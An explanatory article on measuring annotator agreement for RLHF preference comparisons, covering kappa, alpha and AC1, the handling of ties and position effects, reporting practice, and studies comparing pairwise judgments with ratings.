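# Annotator agreement on preference comparisons, and how to set agreement thresholds for RLHF

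## Preference labels, category labels and what agreement measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. Usually, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Annotators often disagree about the same pair. Anyone who pays for this data or trains on it needs to know how much disagreement is too much, but the usual rules of thumb come from a different task, in which annotators sort single items into categories.

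### From choices to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes what became the standard RLHF pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, people write examples of good responses, and the developers fine-tune the model on them. Next, annotators rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the developers break each ranking into pairs (four responses give six pairs, nine give 36). The developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number as a score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step.

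The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the backbone of reward modelling. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. If one annotator picks A and another picks B, their labels push the gap between the two scores in opposite directions, and the formula gives a careless label the same weight as a considered one.

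### Three labelling tasks

Much confusion about agreement comes from comparing figures across tasks that ask different things of the annotator.

In single-item classification, the annotator judges one item on its own and assigns it to a category. For example, a moderator might mark a comment as toxic or not toxic.

In single-item rating, the annotator scores one item on a scale. In one of Lambert's examples, the sentence "Paris is the capital of France, known for the Eiffel Tower" gets 4 out of 5.

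In a preference comparison, the annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Sometimes the annotator can also mark a tie or rate how strong the preference is. In Lambert's example, one response is just "Paris." and the other is longer, adding a date and a mention of the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the longer one.

A five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better" records a comparison rather than a rating, because each number describes a pair of responses. One project can collect comparisons, ratings and category labels. Ouyang and colleagues had their annotators rank responses, score the overall quality of each from 1 to 7, and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

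In a comparison, correctness may not determine which response is better. Both answers in the Paris example name the right city. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is only preferred to the alternative, and both responses may be right or both wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from an early OpenAI RLHF project, describes the same difficulty. The project's comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar, and annotators disagreed significantly even though they understood the task in much the same way and tried to be consistent.

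### Raw agreement, chance agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Suppose two annotators classify 100 comments:

| | Second: toxic | Second: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: toxic | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| First: not toxic | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 45 = 85 comments, so raw agreement is 0.85.

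Some of that agreement would arise even if neither annotator's label depended on the comment's content. Chance agreement is the raw agreement expected if both annotators kept their label frequencies but labelled the comments independently. The first annotator labels 48% of the comments "toxic" and the second 47%, so by chance they would both choose "toxic" for 0.48 × 0.47 = 0.226 of the comments and "not toxic" for 0.52 × 0.53 = 0.276. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.50.

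Cohen's kappa puts the two figures together:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The denominator is the most agreement possible beyond chance, and the numerator is the amount these two annotators reached. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance. Kappa measures agreement, so a value of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of the labels are right. "Chance" is a baseline and does not imply that anyone guessed. Related coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two annotators.

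Correcting for chance matters because chance agreement varies from task to task. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons. First, chance agreement is higher when there are fewer categories. Annotators who label at random, using every category equally often, agree on half the items when there are two categories and on a third when there are three. Second, chance agreement rises, sometimes greatly, when some categories are much more common than others. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the example of a text of about 19,000 words and symbols, of which only some 200 belong to the rare phenomenon that annotators are looking for. If two annotators each marked 200 words or symbols with no overlap, they would still agree on 98% of the text, but their kappa would be slightly below zero.

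*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four text-classification studies in which fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Raw agreement was above 85% in all four, but Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45. Part of that gap may be unstable, because with only 100 texts and so few positives, changing a single label can change alpha a lot.

Chance agreement is easier to estimate for a two-way preference comparison, because it is close to 50% as long as annotators pick the first and second responses about equally often. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project, annotators comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time. With a baseline of 50%, that gives a kappa of 0.44. The toxicity example had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.70, so the difference between the two tasks looks modest in raw agreement but large in kappa.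 Which measure gives the fairer comparison depends on what the figure is for, and the verbal grades that people often attach to ranges of kappa do not help settle that.

### Why teams measure agreement, and what it leaves open

An annotation project usually has no answer key, so it checks whether the labelling process gives the same result when different people carry it out. Artstein argues that agreement between annotators who work independently from the same written guidelines is evidence that the process is reliable, meaning reproducible. This inference also requires a sample that represents the rest of the data and annotators from a well-defined population. Reliability is necessary for correct labels but does not guarantee them.

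*Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012), an earlier talk, uses thermometers to distinguish reliability from validity. A mercury thermometer whose readings vary by 0.1°C is more reliable than an infrared one whose readings vary by 0.4°C. Validity is whether the reading is correct by the desired standard. A mercury thermometer with its scale printed five degrees too high would still be very reliable, even though its readings would be wrong.

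Annotators can agree because they make the same mistake. Artstein and Poesio compare them to two witnesses who share a prejudice. In preference data, the shared mistake is often to prefer a fluent answer that is wrong, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common faults of such data. When both annotators do this, their labels count as agreement, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer highly.

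The effect can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared an automated judge, a model that scores text, with two panels of human annotators who had rated the same items. Each panel was internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. The judge looked strongly validated when compared with one panel, but its scores looked uncorrelated with the other panel's ratings. The panels cannot have been measuring the same quality, and their internal agreement did not reveal this. The study covers one dataset and does not establish which panel, if either, was right.

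Selecting ratings for agreement can raise kappa without improving the ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduced a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness and other attributes, collected up to five annotations per item, kept the three that agreed most, and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with the others. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but keeping the ratings closest to each other raises kappa whether or not the outliers were mistaken, so the increase is weak evidence that the remaining ratings are better.

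Disagreement is just as ambiguous. One user may want a detailed answer that another finds too verbose, as the textbook notes, and neither is making an error. Annotators can also interpret the criterion differently, even if each of them is consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. They think that many RLHF tasks avoid this problem, particularly those with a clear difference in quality between the responses, and that it is worst where the criterion is abstract or touches on values.

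This somewhat weakens the standard argument for measuring agreement. Artstein's reasoning starts from guidelines that define, or are meant to define, one correct label per item. Where no such label exists, low agreement doesn't imply that an annotator made a mistake. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) even notes that agreement is not necessarily meaningful for preference-based evaluation. That is a fair warning against using agreement to grade annotators, but the measure can still be useful. A reward model has to fit whatever labels it receives, and if two people from the same pool often disagree on the same pair, a third person will often disagree with the reward model too, however good it is.

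Researchers also keep using agreement figures out of habit. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who managed annotators calculated agreement and aimed for a high figure, though they acknowledged that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. They felt that outsiders often wouldn't accept their data without it.

### Two contrasts inside one claim

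People who work with preference data often conflate two differences when they say that its agreement is "lower than classification". The first is format, because the annotator compares two responses instead of judging one item. The second is how far the instructions settle what the right label would be. A typical comparison is between "which response is better?" and "does this comment break rule 4?", which differ in both respects.

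A preference comparison can have a more precise criterion than a single-item classification. Lambert notes that if a prompt asks for a description of the ocean entirely in lowercase and only one response complies, a few lines of code can supply the label. In contrast, annotators on OpenAI's InstructGPT project at first had to classify whether an output was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions, still about single outputs, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class.

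An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, shows how much the criterion alone can matter. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second decided whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

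| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.78 even though the posts and the yes-or-no format stayed the same. The detailed guidelines accounted for the difference, since asking about criteria instead of feelings had no effect by itself. The personal-view group's raw agreement is close to the 72% OpenAI's annotators reached when comparing summaries, but its kappa is less than half of theirs. The kappa formula implies a chance agreement of about 67% for that group, because a large majority of its labels were the same answer. A classification task with an open criterion can therefore have the same raw agreement as a preference task but a much lower kappa.

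Agreement can vary widely between criteria even when the annotators stay the same. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two people labelled 240 model-written texts about bushfires on several questions. They agreed every time on whether a text explicitly asserted that there had been arrests for arson (kappa = 1.00), but they agreed on how responsive the narrative was for just 52.5% of the texts (kappa = 0.12).

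Neither study included preference comparisons, so neither shows how the format affects agreement. Measuring that effect requires annotators to judge the same items on the same quality in both formats. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did this with 612 pairs of images and found somewhat higher agreement for direct comparisons (Fleiss' kappa of 0.373) than for comparisons that the researchers derived from ratings (0.306).

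## Computing agreement on preference data

Two teams can report quite different agreement figures from identical votes, because the result also depends on which coefficient they use, how they handle ties, whether they give partial credit for near misses, and what they take the labels to refer to.

A small example shows how much these decisions matter. Two annotators judge the same 200 pairs of responses and answer A, tie or B:

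| | Second: A | Second: tie | Second: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: A | 60 | 12 | 18 | 90 |
| First: tie | 12 | 16 | 12 | 40 |
| First: B | 18 | 12 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 90 | 40 | 70 | 200 |

The two annotators give the same answer on 60 + 16 + 40 = 116 of the 200 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.58. Each answers A on 45% of the pairs, tie on 20% and B on 35%, so chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.20² + 0.35² = 0.365. Cohen's kappa is (0.58 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.34.

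### How many annotators judge each pair

Cohen's kappa fits this example because the same two people judged every pair. Its chance term uses each annotator's own label frequencies, so it needs two identifiable annotators. Large preference projects usually instead send each pair to whoever is free in a pool of contractors, and only some pairs get a second or third label.

Fleiss' kappa suits projects that collect the same number of labels for every response pair, even if different people supply them. Raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave a response pair the same label, averaged over all response pairs. Chance agreement is calculated from the label frequencies of all annotators pooled together.

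With three annotators and no tie option, a pair of responses scores 1 if the vote is unanimous and 1/3 if it splits two to one. If 58% of pairs are unanimous, raw agreement is 0.58 + 0.42/3 = 0.72, the same as in OpenAI's summarisation project. "All three agreed on 58% of pairs" and "annotators agreed 72% of the time" can therefore describe the same data. Raw agreement among three annotators cannot fall below 1/3, because a two-to-one split is the worst case. Fleiss' kappa therefore cannot fall below −0.33 if both labels are used equally often. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, derive the lowest possible raw agreement for any number of annotators choosing between two labels.

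Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha allows the number of labels per pair to vary, so it is the natural choice for a contractor pool. Pairs with only one label do not affect the result. The user also chooses a distance between labels, so alpha can count A versus B as a larger disagreement than A versus a tie.

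Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives selection rules for the evaluation of AI agents that carry over to preference data:

| Labels collected | Unordered labels | Ordered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same two annotators on every pair | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| Three or more per pair, always the same number | Fleiss' kappa | Ordinal alpha |
| Number varies, or some labels are missing | Alpha | Ordinal alpha |

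A common shortcut is to compute Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators and average the results. Caban considers this a mistake when the annotators all judged the same items, because the average mixes differences between annotators with agreement about the items. Averaging is fine if each fixed pair judged a separate batch.

In practice, the choice among these coefficients often matters less than you would expect from the debate about it. In the 200-pair example, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and unweighted alpha all round to 0.34. Menzner and Leidner show that Fleiss' kappa and unweighted alpha differ only by a small-sample correction, which here multiplies expected disagreement by 400/399.

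Cohen's kappa differs from the other two measures when annotators use the labels at different rates. Suppose one annotator picks the first response 70% of the time, the other picks it 50% of the time, and they agree on 72% of pairs. Chance agreement is 0.50 under Cohen's kappa and 0.52 when the label frequencies are pooled, which gives kappas of 0.44 and 0.42. Alpha also pools the frequencies, so *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, slightly overstates the case when it calls alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two annotators with no missing labels.

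### Ties

How ties are handled has a larger effect. Many analyses drop every pair that either annotator called a tie. In the example, that leaves 136 pairs, with 100 agreements and 36 reversals. Raw agreement rises to 0.74, chance agreement to 0.51 and kappa to 0.46. These figures rise only because the analysis discarded 32% of the pairs, probably the closest ones.

At the other extreme, an analyst could replace each tie with a coin flip. Expected raw agreement is then 0.66, chance agreement is about 0.51 and kappa is 0.31. A team that offers no tie button may unknowingly get a similar result if annotators who see no difference click at random. The same opinions can therefore give a kappa from 0.31 to 0.46, depending only on how ties are handled.

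The safest default is to keep ties as a separate label. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMAdBench*, a study of where advertisements should go in a chatbot's answer. They had annotators compare versions of the same answer that differed only in where the advertisement appeared, so having no preference was a meaningful response. They also warn that frequent ties can inflate raw agreement. Two judges who both say "tie" most of the time will often match, even if they disagree about which pairs are close.

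A third label can also raise kappa, because it tends to lower chance agreement. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared language models' verdicts of A, B or tie with human labels. The best setup matched the human label 71.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.549, which implies chance agreement of about 36%. OpenAI's summarisation annotators had almost the same raw agreement with two labels, but a kappa of 0.44. The difference in kappa comes almost entirely from the number of labels and how often each was used.

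Ties can also have different causes. In Soumik's best setup, the model judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and the software recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Some of those ties reflect an inconsistent judge rather than two equally good responses.

If each pair gets one label and the reward model trains only on pairs with a winner, the dropped-tie kappa makes the training data look more reliable than it is. The first annotator in the example picked a winner on 160 pairs. The second picked the same winner on 100 of those (62.5%), picked the opposite one on 36 (22.5%), and called the other 24 (15%) a tie. The dropped-tie kappa excludes those 24 pairs, but the first annotator's labels for them would all go into training.

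### Strength of preference

Unweighted kappa counts A against a tie as just as bad as A against B. Weighted kappa gives partial credit according to how far apart two labels are on an ordered scale:

linear credit = 1 − (steps apart / most steps possible)

quadratic credit = 1 − (steps apart / most steps possible)²

On the scale A, tie, B, two labels that are one step apart earn 0.5 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights. A against B earns nothing. The same credit enters chance agreement, so the gain is smaller than it first looks:

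| Treatment of the 200 pairs | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.58 | 0.365 | 0.34 |
| Linear weights | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.37 |
| Quadratic weights | 0.76 | 0.605 | 0.39 |
| Pairs with any tie dropped | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Weighting assumes that a tie really is the midpoint between A and B. There is a standard model in which this makes sense. Ai and colleagues analysed their votes with Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which adds a tie outcome. If a and b are the strengths of the two responses (e raised to the power of each score), then, leaving out the term for presentation order:

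P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

The number ν sets how readily annotators declare ties. With ν = 1, two equally strong responses tie a third of the time. If one is 25 times as strong as the other, they tie 16% of the time. Ties are most likely when the responses are close in quality, so a tie and a win are a smaller disagreement than two opposite wins. This reasoning fails if annotators also use the tie button for "both are bad" or "I can't tell".

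Longer scales, which run from "A much better" to "B much better", make weighting more important but more awkward. Caban points out that an unweighted coefficient treats annotators who are one point apart on a five-point scale the same as annotators at opposite ends. Weights fix that but can obscure whether annotators chose the same winner, which matters most for a reward model. On a four-step scale of "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" and "B much better", "A slightly" and "B slightly" are one step apart, and so are "A much" and "A slightly". Both pairs therefore get 0.67 with linear weights and 0.89 with quadratic ones, even though a reward model trained only on winners would receive contradictory labels from the first pair and identical labels from the second.

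A project with graded labels should compute kappa twice, once with weights on the full scale and once on only which response was preferred. If the weighted kappa is high and the other is low, the annotators mostly disagree about which response is better when they rate the two as close.

### What the labels name

The label "A" can mean either the response from a particular model or the response shown on the left of the screen. If both annotators saw the same layout, raw agreement is the same under either definition, but kappa can change a great deal.

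Suppose annotators compare responses from an old model and a new one. They agree on 80% of the pairs, and each prefers the new model 80% of the time. If the labels are "new" and "old", chance agreement is 0.80² + 0.20² = 0.68 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. If the same choices are instead labeled "left" and "right", and a coin flip decided which model appeared on the left, each side wins half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60.

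Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. With model names as labels, the baseline is the agreement expected from two people who each vote for the new model 80% of the time without reading the responses. The kappa of 0.38 measures agreement beyond that baseline, which depends on whether the annotators prefer the old model's response on the same pairs. When the first annotator prefers the old model's response, the second does too only half the time. With random sides as labels, kappa also includes their agreement that the new model's responses are generally better.

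The second version is usually more relevant for reward modelling. A reward model's input doesn't identify which system wrote a response, so the reward model has to learn from the text what makes the new model's responses better. When annotators agree because one model is consistently better, that preference is part of what the reward model should learn. Labels that name the model suit a narrower question, such as whether annotators can identify the new model's weak responses.

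If each annotator sees the responses in a separately shuffled order, "left" can refer to different responses for different annotators. In the example, the two annotators would see the same order for half the pairs, and their left/right votes would match on 80% of those pairs and 20% of the rest. Comparing these votes directly is a data-processing error that would by itself reduce raw agreement to 50% and kappa to zero. The fix is to randomly label one response in each pair "response 1" and convert all votes to these labels before computing agreement.

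Separate shuffles are still worthwhile because they prevent a shared habit from being counted as agreement. Suppose two annotators ignore the responses and independently click "left" 70% of the time. If both see each pair in the same order, they agree on 58% of pairs. Kappa is correctly zero when the labels record the screen side, but 0.16 when they record the model. With separate shuffles, the annotators choose the same response on only half the pairs, and kappa is zero under either coding. Position effects can be substantial when responses are similar. Among the eight language models that Ai and colleagues tested as judges, even the most stable changed about a quarter of its decisions when the two responses swapped places.

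### High raw agreement with low kappa

The gap between 0.60 and 0.38 is a mild case of the kappa paradox, or prevalence paradox, in which a dominant label raises chance agreement and so lowers kappa.

In a classification task reported in *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two annotators decided whether documents supported statements in a chatbot's answers, and nearly all the statements were supported. In one set of 131 statements the annotators agreed 95.4% of the time, but kappa was only 0.604. In a related task with 30 statements they disagreed once, and kappa was zero. One annotator had marked every statement as supported, and in that case chance agreement always equals raw agreement, so the numerator of kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about AI harms, reports kappas of zero for the same reason.

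Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) summarises the dispute. Kilem Gwet, who proposed an alternative to kappa, objects that kappa estimates chance agreement from every label, as though annotators had assigned all of them at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve with any measure when nearly all the items are alike. If 29 of 30 statements are supported, the data contain almost no evidence about whether the annotators can spot an unsupported one, and a low kappa correctly reflects that.

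Two alternatives to kappa keep its formula but replace the chance term. Prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for two labels, so it equals 2 × raw agreement − 1. Bennett's S, the version for more labels, sets chance agreement to one divided by the number of labels and gives 0.37 for the 200-pair example. Both are raw agreement on a different scale, so they add no information to it.

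Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as one label becomes more common. With two labels it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of votes for one of them. That equals 0.5 when the labels are balanced, which is also its maximum, and 0.32 when one label takes 80% of the votes. For more labels, the general formula adds up p(1 − p) over all the labels and divides by the number of labels minus one. Here are the results for the example with 80% agreement:

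| Coefficient and coding | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, labels name the model | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| PABAK, either coding | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| AC1, labels name the model | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Cohen's kappa or AC1, labels name a random side | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The main argument for AC1 is its stability. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran et al. (2013) found AC1 more stable than Cohen's kappa on psychiatric diagnoses of 67 patients. Gwet was a co-author. Menzner and Leidner cite separate simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. AC1 also avoids odd results like a kappa of zero from a single disagreement.

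However, AC1 can be high when annotators share only a preference for one label. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who ignored the items and chose one label 80% of the time. Fleiss-type kappa was close to zero, as it should be when labels don't depend on the items, but PABAK was 0.36 and AC1 was 0.53.

Rehman and colleagues compared an automated judge with their two human annotators on whether statements were supported. On one document, the judge matched the humans 93.1% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.926 and a kappa of −0.01. They describe this agreement as very strong and attribute the low kappa to how few statements were unsupported, but they also note that the judge and the humans seldom flagged the same statements as unsupported. Kappa is the more useful measure here because the purpose of such a judge is surely to catch unsupported claims.

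AC1 also needs its own thresholds. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable and that the usual verbal grades for kappa do not apply to AC1. Menzner and Leidner add that researchers should choose a coefficient before they see which one gives the most favorable result.

Two-way preference data mostly avoids this dispute. Randomly choosing which response is labeled "response 1" balances the labels, so all three coefficients give about the same value. The problem can return when most votes are ties, in which case it helps to report how often annotators agree on each label separately.

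### How published work handles this

Caban surveyed 55 papers from 2022 to 2026, mostly about evaluating AI agents, and checked which agreement statistic each one used and whether it fitted the design:

| What the paper reported | Papers |
|---|---|
| No agreement statistic | 26 |
| Raw agreement only | 5 |
| A coefficient that did not fit the design | 11 |
| A suitable coefficient without a stated threshold or rationale | 2 |
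| A suitable coefficient with both | 11 |

Caban counts 26 papers with no chance-corrected statistic, but the total should be 31, because five more reported only raw agreement. This part of the survey is reliable, since three language models independently repeated the coding, and their answers and Caban's had an alpha of 0.834 on which coefficient each paper used.

The headline claim, that about 80% of the papers used mismatched, incomplete or absent statistics, is much less reliable. Alpha was only 0.549 for whether a paper's usage was correct, and the four coders' estimates of the failure rate ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. Caban also picked the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the percentage does not describe the field.

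None of the eight papers in the category for safety, RLHF and preference evaluation passed, but the category seems to include theoretical papers with no annotation of their own. Another of the eight used Fleiss' kappa, which Caban considered the right coefficient, but failed because it gave no source for its verbal grades and reported agreement for only one of its evaluation settings. IndoPref, a preference dataset that passed, is in a different category. The survey is better evidence that preference researchers often leave out chance correction than that they can't do it properly. Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, for example, is one of the five that gave only raw agreement.

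### What to report

Another team can compare its own figure with a published one only if the report states:

- how many pairs received more than one label, how the team selected them, how many annotators judged each pair and how many people were in the pool;
- the question annotators answered and the labels they could choose from, including what a tie meant;
- the share of votes that were ties, how the analysis treated them, and how many pairs it dropped for any reason, including disagreement;
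- what the labels name, whether each annotator saw a separately randomised order, and how often the response on the left won;
- raw agreement, the share of votes for each label, and the exact coefficient, with its weights if it has any;
- a confidence interval, and whether the team chose the coefficient before seeing the results.

For two annotators, the table of counts is more useful than any single coefficient because readers can compute whichever coefficient matches their own method. They can get 0.34, 0.39 or 0.46 from the nine counts in the 200-pair example, but they can't recover the ties from "kappa = 0.46" alone. The R package irrCAC, available from CRAN, can compute Cohen's kappa, alpha, AC1 and several other coefficients from one such table. With more annotators, the equivalent is a file of individual votes with anonymous annotator IDs.

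## Comparisons, ratings and classifications measured side by side

Only a few studies have had the same people label the same material both as comparisons and as separate judgments. Their results differ, largely because some of the studies changed the question as well as the format.

### When a comparison does worse than a yes-or-no label

For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 participants and a range of chatbots, on topics from hobbies to romantic relationships. After each conversation, the participant answered yes-or-no questions about every chatbot response, such as whether it asked a follow-up question. They answered each question twice, once for what the response did and once for what they would have preferred. The participant then compared three versions of the response: the original, a new one the chatbot wrote after receiving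 the participant's preferences, and one the participant wrote.

In a small pilot, three annotators read seven of these conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers. For the yes-or-no label, they predicted whether the participant wanted a particular behaviour. For the comparison, they predicted which of two versions the participant preferred. They agreed with each other much less on the comparisons:

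| Annotators | Yes-or-no: raw agreement | Yes-or-no: kappa | Comparison: raw agreement | Comparison: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 76.4% | 0.44 | 61.2% | 0.21 |
| 1 and 3 | 70.9% | 0.38 | 49.1% | −0.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 76.6% | 0.51 | 62.6% | 0.23 |

The comparisons have lower agreement than the yes-or-no labels both before and after correcting for chance, so the correction does not explain the gap. The chance agreement implied by the kappas is 50% to 51% for the comparisons and 52% to 58% for the yes-or-no labels.

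The two labels measure quite different things, though. Each yes-or-no question covers one behaviour, and some answers are easy to predict. One question is whether the emotional tone was appropriate for the moment, and few people would prefer an inappropriate tone. Annotators can agree on that without reading the conversation, and a kappa pooled across all the questions counts it as agreement beyond chance. The comparison has no such easy cases, because the annotator has to guess how the participant weighed everything about two responses. Some pairs were also probably very similar, since participants could borrow from the first two versions when they wrote the third.

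In both tasks the annotators were predicting someone else's preferences, so the pilot does not measure what a preference dataset would. The exception was Annotator 3, who had been the participant in one of the seven conversations and so was judging their own preferences there. Weeks later, they matched their original answers on 80.5% of the yes-or-no labels but only 60.0% of the comparisons. This is one person and one conversation, and the whole pilot covered only seven. The pilot is reasonable evidence that an overall preference is harder to agree on than a list of specific behaviours, but it does not show whether the difference comes from the format or the question asked.

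### The same quality in both formats

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked the same question about response quality in two formats. They took 720 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. After an hour of training, 33 graduate students each labelled about 40 pairs in both formats. In one round, they rated each response separately for quality, from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or said neither was better, and marked the difference as small or large. The rounds took place at different times with the items reshuffled, and two students labelled each pair. The instructions deliberately left "quality" open to interpretation.

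Quadratically weighted kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first measures agreement on the score of a single response and the second on the difference between two. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore also converted each student's ratings into choices, counting the higher-rated response as the preferred one and equal ratings as a tie.

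| | Choices derived from ratings | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one tie | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Now the comparisons are slightly ahead on kappa and identical answers, but they also produced more outright reversals (19% of pairs against 14%). Since neither format is ahead on every measure, the most sensible reading is that the format made no real difference. Dsouza and Kovatchev reach the same conclusion and point out that it contradicts a common reason for collecting comparisons, the belief that people make them more reliably than ratings.

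A small share of items accounts for much of the disagreement. The students were three or four steps apart on 9.8% of the ratings and 13% of the comparisons. On the comparison scale, three steps apart means that one student thought A was much better and the other thought B was slightly better, or the reverse. With quadratic weights, that 9.8% of the ratings contributes about half of all the disagreement. Dropping the items with gaps this large raised weighted kappa to 0.70 for ratings and 0.72 for comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev take this as a sign that the remaining data is high quality. However, as with HelpSteer2, filtering for agreement raises kappa without making the remaining labels more accurate, so the increase is more useful for showing where the disagreement lies.

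The students mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. The overlap between the two sets of disputed items was 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the sets were identical. Unrelated sets would have an overlap of roughly 0.11 to 0.15, so the two were only weakly related. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format was also only weakly correlated with its size in the other, at 0.2.

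Dsouza and Kovatchev's design can't support their inference that an item's difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. Each item had only two labels, so whether it ended up disputed is partly luck, and two other students might have agreed on it in the same format. To find out how much of the mismatch in disputed items comes from the format, the researchers would have needed to repeat one format and check how many of the same items were disputed both times.

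Their data does allow a different check. A student's own ratings and direct comparisons led to the same choice on 60% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.50. Two different students working in the same format reached only 0.38 or 0.40. Changing the person therefore altered the answer more than changing the format did. (The paper describes agreement across formats as weaker than agreement within one, but that is true only after the disputed items are gone.)

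The image study mentioned earlier, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found a somewhat clearer advantage for comparisons. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of Chinese painting, judged paintings on five qualities, including brush technique and artistic conception. Besides measuring agreement on individual pairs, the researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking of 50 paintings. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W averaged 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for those built from ratings. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

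The researchers report that this advantage remained after they equalised the number of judgments. The adjustment mattered because each expert had compared each painting with about 24 others on each quality but rated it only once. They also found that the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. If comparisons were a poor format for matters of taste, it should have been smaller for those qualities.

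### Ranking and scoring in earlier language research

Language researchers preferred ranking to scoring long before RLHF. The underlying method, comparative judgment, dates from a 1927 paper by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 2007, the organisers of the main annual evaluation of machine translation found that annotators agreed more when they ranked several translations of a sentence than when they scored each one for fluency and adequacy. In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad reported a similar result for sentiment. Scores were more reproducible when people picked the most and least positive of a few terms than when they rated each term on a scale.

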